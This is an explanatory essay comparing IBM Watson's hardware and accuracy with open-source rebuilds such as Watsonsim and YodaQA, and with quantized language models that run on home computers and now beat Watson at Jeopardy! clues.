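Watson had so much memory mainly for speed. Dow put the text at only about 1 TB and explained that IBM kept it in memory because spinning disks were too slow. Morgan added that IBM stored some data on more than one server so that a breakdown would not stop the game. A user who can wait a minute for an answer can leave the text on a drive. Pearson noted on the IBM site that 1 TB already fitted on a single USB drive from a computer shop. Consumer solid-state drives, which have no moving parts and find data about a hundred times faster than spinning disks, reached 1 TB in 2013 with Samsung's 840 EVO, at about $650.

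The computers IBM used to develop Watson give a better idea of how much memory the program needs. Brown and colleagues describe a cluster of several hundred ordinary servers. The ones that ran experiments each had eight cores and 32 to 80 GB of memory, while the search engines and large dictionaries were on separate machines with 16 to 48 GB. A home computer would have to do both jobs, so it might need 100 GB or somewhat more. The Ryzen 9 3950X, a desktop processor released in 2019, supports 128 GB.

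**Memory bandwidth** is the rate at which a processor can read data from memory, and it can limit a program's speed even when the processor itself is fast. According to IBM's technical overview, the Power 750 had slots for 32 memory modules running at 1,066 MHz. Each module of that type delivers at most 8.5 GB per second, which limited each server to 273 GB per second and Watson as a whole to about 25 TB per second.

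A desktop with the Ryzen 9 9950X has a memory bandwidth of about 90 GB per second, a third of that of one Watson server. Apple's Mac Studio passed a single server in March 2022, with 800 GB per second and up to 128 GB of memory. The RTX 5090 reaches 1.8 TB per second, but only for the 32 GB of memory on the card. Bandwidth matters even more for language models than it did for Watson.

In March 2025 Apple began selling a Mac Studio with 32 cores, 512 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 819 GB per second for $9,499. It has as many cores as a Power 750 and as much memory as a Power 750 can hold. Thirty-two of these computers would have as much memory as Watson and slightly more bandwidth. They would also have about as much processing power if each core is worth three of Watson's, which is a generous assumption because a quarter of the Mac's cores are slower, low-power ones. They would cost about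 $304,000, a tenth of what Watson's servers cost in 2011. A small company could afford that, but 32 machines are hardly a home computer.

So "matching Watson's computing power" has several dates, and on most measures of the whole machine it hasn't happened yet.

| Measure | Home hardware matched one Watson server | Home hardware matched all 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic, graphics card | before 2011 | October 2022 |
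| 64-bit arithmetic, desktop processor | November 2019 | not yet |
| Memory | 2023 | not yet |
| Memory bandwidth | March 2022 | not yet |

For someone who only wants Watson's answers, the column for one server is more relevant, though still stricter than necessary. A desktop from about 2019 had enough cores and memory to run a program like Watson at under a minute per question. On this measure, Kelly's forecast that Watson would run on a small server by about 2020 was roughly right about the hardware.

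### The computing behind the experiments

Developing Watson took far more computing than using it to answer questions. Ferrucci and colleagues report that the team ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, averaging about 2,000 CPU-hours each. A CPU-hour here appears to mean one core working for an hour. A typical experiment tested the system on about 3,500 questions, which at 20 to 30 core-minutes per question would take about 1,200 to 1,750 core-hours, close to the reported average.

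The experiments took about 11 million CPU-hours in total. Running them all would take 159 days of continuous work on Watson's own 2,880 cores, or 78 years on a 16-core desktop with cores of the same speed. If modern cores are three times as fast, the desktop would need 26 years. Brown and colleagues later counted more than 7,000 experiments over about four years. If the later experiments were as large as the earlier ones, the total would be 14 million CPU-hours, or 33 years on the desktop with modern cores.

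A hobbyist would notice the difference as waiting time. IBM's team averaged five experiments a day, and its cluster could finish one in a few hours. An average experiment would take 42 hours on the modern desktop, so the hobbyist could run about 200 a year. IBM's largest regular job was retraining the system on more than 14,000 questions and retesting it. The training questions alone would take the desktop four to six days. Brown and colleagues stress that changes worth less than half a percentage point were rarely distinguishable from chance on a few thousand questions, so the hobbyist could not save much time by using smaller tests.

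A group could manage it much more easily. A hundred volunteers with modern 16-core desktops, running day and night, could supply the equivalent of 11 million old CPU-hours in about 95 days. Renting the computers instead would cost a little over $180,000, assuming a price of five cents per core-hour. The volunteers who trained Leela Chess Zero pooled their machines, but their task was easier to divide because practice games can run around the clock unsupervised. IBM's researchers, by contrast, had to study the errors from one experiment before they knew what to try in the next.

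A rebuilder would not have to repeat every experiment, because many tested ideas that IBM then dropped, and the published papers describe the ideas that worked. But nobody knows what share of the 11 million hours the rebuilder's own testing and retraining would take. Repeating all 11 million hours in the three years that IBM took would require a home computer nearly nine times as fast as the 16-core desktop.

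## Attempts to rebuild Watson with free software

Before IBM committed to *Jeopardy!*, David Ferrucci wanted to know whether building a machine to play it required a company. Baker's *Could Watson Have Been Defeated by Homebrew?*, an excerpt from a book about Watson, says that in early 2007 Ferrucci feared that the machine would fail, or that IBM would spend tens of millions of dollars and then lose the race to a lone hacker in a garage who had combined free software with Wikipedia.

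### One researcher and one month

Ferrucci tested the second fear by having James Fan play the hacker. Fan had just joined IBM with a new doctorate and had never been involved in the annual question-answering contests. In February 2007, Ferrucci gave him 500 old clues and one month to build a *Jeopardy!* system by himself. The result was called Basement Baseline.

Fan had neither a knowledge base nor a program for recognizing types of answer, so he used Google and Wikipedia instead. When he typed clues into Google, the first Wikipedia page in the results was about the answer for one or two clues in ten. One clue was a mock tweet that punned on "Czech", named the story "A Hunger Artist" and asked Max Brod to burn a laptop. Its odd grammar would have been hard to parse, but Google matched the key words and returned the page on Franz Kafka, the correct answer. Fan then added other features,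 but he ran out of time before building a way to estimate confidence, so the system could not determine when to buzz.

In March the team compared Basement Baseline with PIQUANT, IBM's question-answering system, which four people had been developing for six years. According to Baker, Fan's system did almost as well on several measures.

Baker says PIQUANT answered 30 percent of the clues correctly, but Ferrucci and colleagues report 13 percent on 500 randomly chosen clues, after four weeks of adapting it to the quiz. Their figure is more reliable because their team ran the test. Both report 47 percent accuracy on the 5 percent of clues PIQUANT was most confident about, so they seem to describe the same test. Baker may have confused PIQUANT's score on the clues with the 33 percent it scored on the simpler TREC questions.

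IBM and Carnegie Mellon University tested OpenEphyra, an open-source question-answering system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon. Using live web search, OpenEphyra answered 45 percent of the 2002 TREC questions correctly. After minimal adaptation for *Jeopardy!* clues, it answered fewer than 15 percent of them correctly, and its confidence estimates were unreliable.

In 2007, a hobbyist could probably have answered 10 to 15 percent of the clues correctly, either by downloading OpenEphyra or by spending a month writing a program like Fan's. Ferrucci was relieved that this was far too low to threaten IBM, but it was also embarrassingly close to what IBM had achieved with 24 person-years of work on PIQUANT.

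### A recipe without the program

Two days after the match ended in February 2011, the IBM consultant Tony Pearson posted instructions for building a "Watson Jr." in a basement. The version on IBM's support site calls for three PCs, each with a four-core processor, at least 8 GB of memory and a 300 GB disk. One PC handles the screen and keyboard, another does most of the analysis, and the third stores the documents. All the software is free, including UIMA, the framework that IBM used to connect Watson's components and had already released as open source.

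Pearson meant it as a summer project for college students and limited the system to questions that began in a few fixed ways, such as "Who is" or "Where is". He gave detailed advice on cables and Linux versions, but only a brief note on the program that would analyze the text, which he called a "small matter of programming", an old industry joke. Watson's code ran to half a million lines. Pearson also told readers to skip search optimization, which he thought affected only speed, but in IBM's later tests, Watson's search method improved accuracy by about 16 points.

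The post includes no test results. In 2014 Pearson added a note that IBM was worried businesses might think they could set up their own systems from open-source and home-made code. IBM recommended its commercial products instead and asked him to drop "Watson Jr." from the title.

IBM could have supplied the missing program. At a Linux Foundation meeting shortly after the match, Eric Brown of the Watson team explained how much the system relied on free software such as Linux and Hadoop. Bradley Kuhn, a free-software advocate in the audience, asked why Watson itself was proprietary. According to Kuhn's account, *Software Freedom Is Elementary, My Dear Watson* (2011), Brown replied that IBM was working with universities to provide a framework for their research. Kuhn also asked when IBM would release the source code and under what license. Brown talked about licenses IBM had sometimes used but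 did not say whether it would ever release the code.

Kuhn concluded that academics would get the ideas and nobody would get the code. He was not neutral, having written most of his post before asking the question, but he was right that the outsiders who tried to rebuild Watson would have to work from IBM's papers. He compared publishing such papers without code to a chemist publishing results without the methods or raw data. The comparison is a little unfair to IBM, whose papers describe the methods at length, though outsiders still have to write the scorers themselves.

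### Watsonsim

University classes made the first serious attempts. Students at Columbia University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute reconstructed parts of the pipeline, and in spring 2014 a class at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte tried to build nearly all of it. Its teacher, Wlodek Zadrozny, shares patents on Watson's methods with Ferrucci, and IBM contributed lecture material, so these students had better guidance than most outsiders would have.

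*Watsonsim* (Gallagher, Zadrozny and colleagues, 2014) describes how the class began with the simplest system that could work, which searched Wikipedia with Lucene, one of the free search engines in Watson, and offered the titles of matching articles as answers. The class then added Indri, another free search engine in Watson, along with Microsoft's Bing, scorers that count the words and phrases a clue shares with a passage, and a ranking method trained on old clues. By the end of the semester, Watsonsim's first answer was right for 187 of 1,000 *Jeopardy!* clues. For 503 of the clues, the right answer was not among the candidates.

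Search limits caused most of the trouble, because gathering evidence on every candidate answer takes a huge number of queries. Google allowed 100 automated queries a day. The students saved old results and pooled their daily quotas, but the saved results became useless whenever they improved the queries, and they left Google out of their measurements. Bing allowed 5,000 queries a month, which was enough for two full measurements that semester.

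Indri ran on the students' own machines and had no quota, but each query took about four seconds. A test of 100 questions needed more than 100,000 queries, which would take over four and a half days if run one after another. The students suspected that they had configured Indri badly but could not find a mistake, so they used it only to find candidate answers, not to gather evidence.

The students also learned that adding candidate answers can make a system less accurate. They tried adding Wikipedia redirects, which are alternative titles that lead to an article. The share of clues with the right answer among the candidates rose from 22 to 28 percent, but accuracy fell from 12 to 6 percent because the ranking couldn't reliably separate the right answers from all the extra wrong ones.

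Sean Gallagher, one of the students, kept working on the system for a master's thesis. *Empirical Methods in an Open Domain Question Answering System* (Gallagher, 2015) reports a peak accuracy of 41 percent on randomly selected *Jeopardy!* clues, more than twice the score after one semester.

Watsonsim's queries averaged 14 terms, and a search that requires all of them misses many useful documents. Accepting documents that contained only some of the terms improved accuracy by about 10 percent over the strict search, but made the system almost five times slower.

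The peak score also depended on a different ranking method, the *support vector machine*. In logistic regression, which Watson used, a higher score on any one measure either always counts for an answer or always counts against it. A support vector machine can also be trained to score middling values highest. This helps with measures such as how common an answer's words are, since Gallagher found that very common and very rare answers both tended to be wrong. The method is hard to tune, though. Gallagher mapped its accuracy across thousands of settings and found 463 peaks, only two of which reached the highest accuracy. Testing a single setting on about 1,000 questions' worth of data took more than four days of processor time, and the best setting could change whenever someone added a scorer.

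The other gains came from many small scorers, as they had at IBM. Removing any one of them made almost no difference, and none was useful alone. Unlike Watson, Watsonsim still used a web search engine, Bing. Gallagher had to filter out pages from J! Archive, where the system could have found the clue with its answer.

Over two years, 17 people contributed code, but Gallagher wrote 86 percent of the lines. In that time, the project ran more than 5,600 experiments on a 40-core university cluster. A project that depends so heavily on one student is unlikely to continue after that student graduates. The 41 percent in the thesis remains the project's best-known result.

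### YodaQA

The other main attempt began at brmlab, a hackerspace (a shared workshop) in Prague. The project's wiki page, *Brmson*, calls it "our very own IBM Watson", built from open-source software and without a supercomputer. It was meant to answer general trivia questions and practical ones, such as when members have to pay their fees. The plan was to combine existing programs and write as little code as possible.

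Its founder, Petr Baudiš, was an experienced programmer who had been on the original development team of Git, the version-control system that most programmers now use. He had also written one of the strongest programs for playing Go. But in *brmson (YodaQA)*, slides from his first year as a doctoral student in Prague, he describes himself as a newbie in natural language processing (Baudiš, 2014).

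Baudiš first built a system called BlanQA from parts of OpenEphyra and a shared toolkit described in OAQA's *Open advancement*. The toolkit came out of an initiative that IBM and Carnegie Mellon had started to help researchers reuse and replicate one another's work, so it is the closest match to the university framework Brown had mentioned. BlanQA worked, but Baudiš found that the toolkit's design prevented him from plugging in most components written by others, its code was hard to follow, and its documentation was poor. He abandoned BlanQA and wrote YodaQA from scratch, following a simplified version of Watson's published design.

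In August 2014, YodaQA answered 29 of 200 TREC questions correctly, or 14.5 percent. Its candidate answers included the right one for 134 of the questions, but it ranked candidates with a crude, untuned formula. Baudiš then replaced the formula with logistic regression trained on 81 features of each answer and added DBpedia, a free database of facts extracted from Wikipedia.

In *Modeling of the Question Answering Task in the YodaQA System*, Baudiš and Šedivý report that YodaQA answered 32.6 percent of 430 trivia questions correctly, taking an average of 30 seconds per answer. It ran on Baudiš's home server, which had an AMD FX-8350 processor and 24 GB of memory, as much as Pearson's three PCs combined.

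The questions came mostly from TREC, along with some that internet users had asked BlanQA in a chat room. Baudiš and Šedivý had removed ambiguous and outdated questions and corrected the list of accepted answers. This was reasonable, since correct answers can be marked wrong when the answer key is old, but it also made the test easier. On the unmodified TREC questions, YodaQA's accuracy was 25.1 percent.

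At this stage, Baudiš was aiming below Watson's level. His target was 35 percent accuracy, with the right answer among the candidates for 75 percent of questions (Baudiš 2015, *brmson (YodaQA)*). YodaQA beat the second figure and nearly reached the first, then more or less stopped improving on general questions. The program's download page, brmson's *YodaQA*, reports about 33 percent accuracy and describes the system as "embarrassingly often wrong". *YodaQA Technology*, a later presentation from eClub, the Prague student program where Baudiš worked with several undergraduates, reports 35 percent for questions answered from Wikipedia text.

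The team did much better on narrower subjects. YodaQA used databases to answer a collection of movie questions and scored 62.9 percent, against 59.9 for Google. *YodaQA's abilities are enlarged by traffic domain* (Marek, 2016) describes a version that answered questions about traffic on Prague's streets.

In April 2016, on the blog that later carried Marek's post, Baudiš reported a small contest between computers and people. An outsider had chosen 30 questions, and the 26 people who took part typically got about 15 right. YodaQA got 18. It correctly gave the capital of Zimbabwe and the atomic number of potassium, but when asked how long Albert Einstein lived, it answered "Germany". Another program, which combined YodaQA with services such as Google and Wolfram Alpha, got 25, one more than the best human. Most of the questions were much plainer than *Jeopardy!* clues, so the results aren't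 comparable with those of the 2011 contest.

By then Baudiš had a startup, Ailao, with a few customers. In *Research at Ailao*, Baudiš (2016) announced that two other doctoral students had joined him and that the company would also work on documents. The three went on to found Rossum, which makes software that reads invoices. In Rossum's *Founder Interview with Chief AI Architect Petr Baudiš*, he recalls that YodaQA started as an engineering project, but he could not make real progress without finding a way for the program to understand sentences. This led him to neural networks and, indirectly, to reading invoices, a problem he and his partners were surprised to find no one had solved well.

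One of the founders told StartupYard, a startup program in Prague, that members of the IBM team tested YodaQA from time to time. Researchers used its cleaned-up questions to test later systems, including Facebook's DrQA. But YodaQA's main developer had found paid work that used the same skills. When Rossum was sold in 2026, CzechCrunch (2026) estimated the price at billions of Czech crowns, or at least tens of millions of dollars.

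### Which scores can be compared

Scores can be compared only within a column of this table. YodaQA's 32.6 percent, next to Watsonsim's 41 and Watson's 71, does not show that Watsonsim was the better rebuild, because YodaQA answered different and easier questions. The choice of questions can change a score greatly. OpenEphyra got 45 percent on TREC questions and less than 15 percent on *Jeopardy!* clues.

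| System | Work behind it | *Jeopardy!* clues | Unmodified TREC questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT | 4 people for 6 years | 13% | about 33% |
| OpenEphyra | university project | under 15% | 45% |
| Watsonsim, 2014 | one class for a semester | 18.7% | |
| Watsonsim, 2015 | 17 contributors over 2 years | 41% | |
| YodaQA, 2015 | about 24 person-months in all | | 25.1% |
| Watson | about 20 people for 3 years by 2010 | 71.1% | 67% |

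The *Jeopardy!* column is more reliable than the TREC column because every score in it comes from a sample of ordinary clues, although Watsonsim had web search and Watson did not. The TREC column mixes questions from different years, and OpenEphyra also used live web search to score 45 percent.

Gallagher recognized that the test sets differed but suggested that the comparison with YodaQA might still be informative, because IBM's system did about equally well on both kinds of question. But it did so only after IBM had adapted it, and nobody adapted YodaQA to *Jeopardy!*, where it would probably have scored well below 25 percent.

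After two years, the small group of students behind Watsonsim had reached 41 percent. IBM's Watson was at about 30 percent in December 2007 and above 50 percent by September 2008, so the students were roughly where IBM had been in the first half of 2008, about a year into its own project. In *Explaining Watson*, Zadrozny, de Paiva and Moss (2015) knew of no system outside IBM that was as accurate as a *Jeopardy!* champion.

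### Where the points were lost

Dividing each system's accuracy by the share of questions for which its candidates included the right answer shows how often it picked that answer when it was available. This separates ranking failures from search failures.

| System and questions | Right answer among candidates | Accuracy | Picked when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, *Jeopardy!* | 87% | 71.3% | 82% |
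| Watsonsim 2014, *Jeopardy!* | 49.7% | 18.7% | 38% |
| YodaQA 2014, TREC | 67.0% | 14.5% | 22% |
| YodaQA 2015, TREC | 62.2% | 25.1% | 40% |
| YodaQA 2015, cleaned-up questions | 79.3% | 32.6% | 41% |

YodaQA's search was fairly good, at least for simple questions, and its main weakness was ranking. If it had ranked answers as well as Watson, it would have scored about 65 percent on the cleaned-up questions. Watsonsim was weak at both search and ranking. In 2014 it would have scored below 50 percent even with perfect ranking. A year later it scored 41 percent, still less than the 50 percent Watson scored after IBM removed all its evidence scorers. This suggests that much of the remaining gap was due to search.

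The Watsonsim team thought they needed more text than Wikipedia. Too little text may be part of the problem, but nearly all *Jeopardy!* answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, so for most of the missed clues, the students' collection probably contained an article on the answer that their queries failed to retrieve. IBM had similarly found that PIQUANT had text containing the answer for more than 90 percent of the clues it was tested on.

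The rebuilds also fell short on confidence estimation, the part of Watson that mattered most for the game. Basement Baseline had no confidence estimate, and OpenEphyra's was unreliable. Watsonsim and YodaQA both calculated a confidence for each answer, but Watsonsim always answered anyway, and both projects judged their systems by accuracy over all questions. Watson got 85 percent right on the 70 percent of questions it was surest of. Nobody published a precision curve for Watsonsim or YodaQA, so their accuracy on the same share of questions is unknown.

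About 20 IBM researchers worked on Watson for three years, which comes to about 720 person-months. YodaQA took about 24, a thirtieth as much. The slides from August 2014 show what more labour would have gone into. Baudiš went through the wrong answers one by one, as IBM's researchers had. YodaQA failed to name the American military base in Cuba because the question said "US" and the text said "U.S.". It couldn't give the depth of Crater Lake because its search never reached the main article on the lake. Each of these faults has a simple fix, but a system can have hundreds of them, and Baudiš was working through them mostly by himself, while IBM had a team.

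Labour can't be the whole explanation, because PIQUANT took twelve times as much labour as YodaQA and still scored only 13 percent on *Jeopardy!* clues. IBM's accuracy began to rise quickly only after the team gave up on PIQUANT and rebuilt nearly everything, including how it ran experiments. Later rebuilders learned that lesson from IBM's papers without having to discover it themselves, which probably explains how a class of students could beat PIQUANT's score in one semester.

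Releasing Watson's code would have made most of this work unnecessary. Outsiders would still have had to retrain the ranking and replace any reference works IBM had licensed, but they would have started with working scorers and search methods. Instead they had to write their own, and small projects with little time chose simple ones. In 2014, Watsonsim took its answers only from article titles. YodaQA did not gather extra evidence for its best candidate answers, a step Baudiš had listed as future work.

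### Whether hardware was the limit

The rival explanation is that home computers and a small cluster were too weak, and some evidence supports it. Baudiš and Šedivý note that YodaQA could do better if it took longer than 30 seconds per answer. The students at Charlotte had scorers that parsed the grammar of every passage, but these were too slow to use. Gallagher's looser search was more accurate but took five times as long.

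But these systems didn't have to answer within three seconds, as Watson did. A hobbyist who wanted more accuracy could have let YodaQA run for five minutes, and Baudiš would have had good reason to publish the higher score if the gain had been large. Memory wasn't the obstacle either. Watsonsim needed only about 1.5 GB and YodaQA about 8 GB, so both would have fitted easily on an ordinary PC of the time.

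IBM's own tests are stronger evidence that hardware alone was not enough. In 2007 the company had ample hardware and ignored answering speed when it tested PIQUANT, but the system still got 87 percent of the clues wrong. Better software later raised YodaQA's score on TREC questions from 14.5 to 25.1 percent in well under a year on one person's home computer, although the two sets of questions were not identical.

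Hardware slowed development. Baudiš limited his tests to 200 questions in 2014 because a run took three to four hours on his home computer. *YodaQA* (Baudiš, 2015) reports that by the following spring he could run 430 training questions and 430 test questions in two to three hours. With 430 questions and an accuracy of about a third, a score can easily be off by two percentage points in either direction through luck. Comparing two versions on the same questions reduces this error but doesn't remove it. By 2010 IBM was improving Watson by half a point at a time, and Baudiš could not have detected improvements that small.

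The Charlotte cluster was similarly limited. Its 40 cores, running nonstop for two years, could have supplied about 700,000 core-hours, a sixteenth of what IBM used. Gallagher ran about as many experiments as IBM, but they covered only a little over a million questions in total. That is an average of fewer than 200 per experiment, while IBM typically used about 3,500.

A faster computer would have helped Gallagher more than Baudiš. Gallagher had over 100,000 old clues with answers and could have run bigger tests right away, while Baudiš had only 867 usable questions. The TREC contests of 1999 and 2000 had more, but they needed cleaning up by hand, and he and Šedivý didn't have the resources for that.

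## Answering the same questions with a language model at home

Volunteers and students never rebuilt Watson at full strength, but a home computer running a language model can now answer *Jeopardy!* clues more accurately than Watson did. Language models work so differently from DeepQA that IBM's published design is almost no help in making one.

### DrQA

After Watson and before today's language models, some programs searched for documents much as Watson did, but then used a neural network to read them. A well-known example is DrQA, which Chen, Fisch and colleagues built at Stanford University and Facebook and described in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017).

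DrQA's search step compares the words and word pairs in a question with those in about 5 million Wikipedia articles and returns the five best matches. A neural network then reads every paragraph of those articles. It scores each word as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, and DrQA returns the stretch of up to 16 words whose start and end scores have the highest product. The network learned this from 87,000 questions that people wrote about particular Wikipedia paragraphs.

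The team compared DrQA with YodaQA on two sets of questions.

| Questions | DrQA | YodaQA |
|---|---|---|
| TREC questions, as cleaned up for YodaQA | 25.4% | 31.3% |
| WebQuestions | 20.7% | 39.8% |

WebQuestions consists of questions that people typed into Google, with answers from a database called Freebase. Unlike DrQA, YodaQA could look things up in Freebase, which probably explains much of the second gap. Still, DrQA came from a well-funded lab and scored lower than YodaQA, which a doctoral student had built mostly alone.

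Like the amateur rebuilds, DrQA often failed to pick out an answer that was in the articles it retrieved. The five articles contained the answer to 86 percent of the TREC questions, but DrQA picked it out for only about 30 percent of those. In another test, the network found the answer 69.5 percent of the time when Chen and colleagues gave it the right paragraph, 49.4 percent when they gave it the right article, and 27.1 percent when it had to search all of Wikipedia.

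### Answering from parameters alone

A language model can answer a question without searching anything. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

During training, the network processes a huge amount of text, and the training program slightly adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that came next in the text more likely. After enough sentences about Ford's pardon, "Nixon" becomes the likely continuation of a question about who received it. The finished model contains no sentence about the pardon that a user could look up, and it can't reliably identify the source of the fact.

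*Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026) gives an idea of how much a model has to leave out. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or roughly 70 TB of text. Its parameters fit in a 9 GB file, about one eight-thousandth the size of that text.

Watson had separate components to work out which word in a clue stood for the answer and what type of thing the answer was. A language model learns these skills in training. Noever and McKee found that a clue's dollar value, which reflects how hard the show's writers thought it was, made little difference to Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy. The model got 71 percent of the easy clues right and 64 percent of the hard ones.

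The first language models to reach Watson's level ran in data centers. *An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT* (O'Leary, 2023) tested OpenAI's and Google's chatbots on the clues from the 2011 match. The chatbots were about as accurate as Watson on the clues it had been confident about. In *Let's Play Jeopardy! with LLMs* (2024), Looney tested models on old clues as a hobby and called it "a weekend project".

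### How much memory a model needs

Whether a model runs well at home depends mainly on whether it fits in memory. The parameters take up

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually release models with 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 GB of memory, nearly twice the 32 GB on an RTX 5090, the consumer graphics card with the most memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the model needs 15 GB, which leaves about half the card's memory free.

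Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger than four bits per parameter would require. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who tests models on his own computers, lists Qwen3.6-27B at 55.6 GB in full and 16.8 GB in a common 4-bit version. The smaller file uses nearly five bits per parameter because the format keeps some parameters at higher precision and also stores scaling factors.

A model also needs working memory for the text it is dealing with. For every token, it keeps some intermediate results so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The amount depends on the design. According to Qwen, Alibaba's research lab, its Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, has 64 layers, of which 16 keep a record that grows with the text. In each of these, a token adds two lists of 4 × 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, the total is

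2 × 4 × 256 × 16 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token

A *Jeopardy!* clue of 30 tokens needs only about 2 MB of working memory, and ten thousand tokens of documents need about 0.7 GB. The longest text the model handles without special settings, 262,144 tokens, needs 17 GB. If the 4-bit file is as large as its predecessor's, the parameters and working memory with a text that long total 34 GB, slightly too much for the card.

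The largest open-weight models are far too big for the memory of a single graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter and 500 GB at 4 bits. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026) reports that Alibaba has released the weights of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. At 4 bits it needs 1.2 TB, which would fill the memory of 38 RTX 5090s or most of the memory of three Mac Studios with 512 GB each. This is less than a tenth of Watson's memory, but few people have that much at home.

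Between these extremes, Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025) estimates that a laptop with 128 GB of memory, shared between its processor and graphics chip, can run models with nearly 200 billion parameters. Most laptops have much less memory. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) lists gaming laptops with 4 to 24 GB of graphics memory. A 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter but only about 4 GB at 4 bits, so many of these laptops can run the 4-bit version.

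### What quantization costs

Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the program divides the parameters into small groups and stores a scaling factor for each group. If the scaling factor is 0.1, the program stores a parameter of 0.234 as 2 and later converts it back to 0.2. Each rounding error is small, but the model has billions of them.

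At 8 bits, the loss seems negligible. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8* is an 8-bit version that uses one scaling factor for each block of 128 parameters. It comes with a statement that its test results are nearly identical to the original's.

The evidence on rounding a model's parameters to 4 bits is mixed. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained small models on invented biographies until they could hold no more facts, then rounded the parameters. Rounding to 8 bits did no harm, but 4 bits cut the information a model could hold by about two-thirds. This is close to a worst case, because a model that isn't full has spare capacity and current 4-bit formats use more careful rounding.

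The results on *Jeopardy!* clues are more encouraging. Noever and McKee tested models at 4 bits, and the models scored at most about three points lower than in another study, which presumably ran them at full precision. The two studies marked answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but it would probably have revealed a large loss of accuracy.

### Why memory sets the speed

To produce a token, the processor has to read from memory every parameter the model uses for that token. Dividing the memory bandwidth by the size of those parameters therefore gives an upper limit on the number of tokens per second.

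| Hardware | Bandwidth | Most tokens per second from a 16.8 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop processor, 2024 | 90 GB per second | 5 |
| Mac Studio, 512 GB | 819 GB per second | 49 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,800 GB per second | 107 |

Arithmetic rarely limits speed when one person is using the model. An RTX 5090 can do nearly 60 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a byte holds two parameters, and each needs only a multiplication and an addition, so the card spends most of its time waiting for memory.

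If several questions arrive together, the graphics card can read the model's parameters once and use them for every question. Noever and McKee sent 32 clues at a time to a single workstation card, and Qwen2.5-14B processed 529,939 clues in 4.6 hours, or 32 a second. At three seconds a clue, Watson would have needed 18 days.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. In these *mixture-of-experts* models, a small part of the network selects a few of many subnetworks, called experts, to process the token. Using fewer parameters per token makes them faster. On Willison's hardware, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters produced 103 tokens per second, while Qwen3.6-27B, which uses all its parameters for each token, produced about 26.

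The computer still has to store all the experts, because the next token may need different ones. GLM 5.2, for example, has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion for each token (Osman, 2026, *The Desktop Frontier*). At 4 bits per parameter, those 40 billion would take 20 GB and fit on a gaming card, but the whole model takes 372 GB. Osman says the whole model needs a high-end workstation or a server with eight professional cards. An owner could leave most of it on a solid-state drive, but at 10 GB per second, reading the parameters for one token might take up to two seconds.

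### Whether a home computer beats Watson

Watson's accuracy was 71.1 percent in IBM's large test on unseen clues. Noever and McKee use a higher figure, 75.4 percent, but it comes only from the clues in the televised match, so IBM's larger test is the better measure.

Two studies have tested several models small enough to run at home on *Jeopardy!* clues. Noever and McKee gave five models 1,384 clues, and a language model checked the answers that didn't match the official wording. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested many more models, but scored them in a way that gives partial credit when an answer shares only some words with the correct one.

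| Model | Noever and McKee, share right | Ettinger and colleagues, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.7% | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.9% | 70.9 |
| Phi-3 14B | 58.2% | |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.5% | |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.9% | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | | 80.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | | 84.0 |

Qwen2.5 14B is about level with Watson. On the full set of 529,939 clues, it scored 67.0 percent under strict marking, which rejects some correct answers that are worded differently. Noever and McKee estimate that counting those answers would add 3 to 5 points, bringing the score to 70 to 72 percent. Qwen2.5 32B may be slightly better than Watson, but it was tested on only 1,384 clues, so its score could easily be off by two points by chance.

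Google's Gemma models are clearly better. For the three models in both studies, Ettinger and colleagues' scores are between 0 and 3 points higher than Noever and McKee's. If the difference is similar for Gemma 2 27B, it would get 77 to 81 percent of clues right, at least 6 points more than Watson. Google released it in June 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, so a home computer has probably been able to beat Watson's accuracy since then.

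As in chess, people had powerful enough hardware years before the program was available. A 4-bit model of this size fits on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 GB of memory. Osman uses his to run newer models with 27 billion parameters.

Old clues are easy to find online, so models' training data almost certainly includes many of them, along with the answers. To find out how much this matters, Noever and McKee tested Qwen2.5 14B on 8,950 clues the show broadcast after the model's training ended. It answered 65.0 percent correctly, compared with 67.0 percent on the whole collection. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic, correctly answered 95 percent of 300 new clues and 96 percent of 300 from the whole collection.

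A model that had mainly memorized clues would have done much worse on the new ones, so memorization probably adds only a point or two. Nobody has published the same test for Gemma, but a loss of two points would still leave it ahead of Watson.

Noever and McKee also claim that Watson would score zero on new clues because its documents were fixed. They didn't test this claim, which is almost certainly wrong. Watson reached its 71.1 percent on unseen clues, and most new *Jeopardy!* clues are about old facts, which Watson could still find in its documents.

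Watson got about 85 percent right on the 70 percent of clues it was most confident about. There seems to be no comparable figure for a home-sized model, but we can calculate how well it would have to choose which clues to skip. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 clues right and may skip 30. To match Watson, it must skip about 10 of its 20 wrong answers, whereas skipping at random would remove about 6. A model that gets 71 right must skip a larger share, about 19 of its 29 wrong answers.

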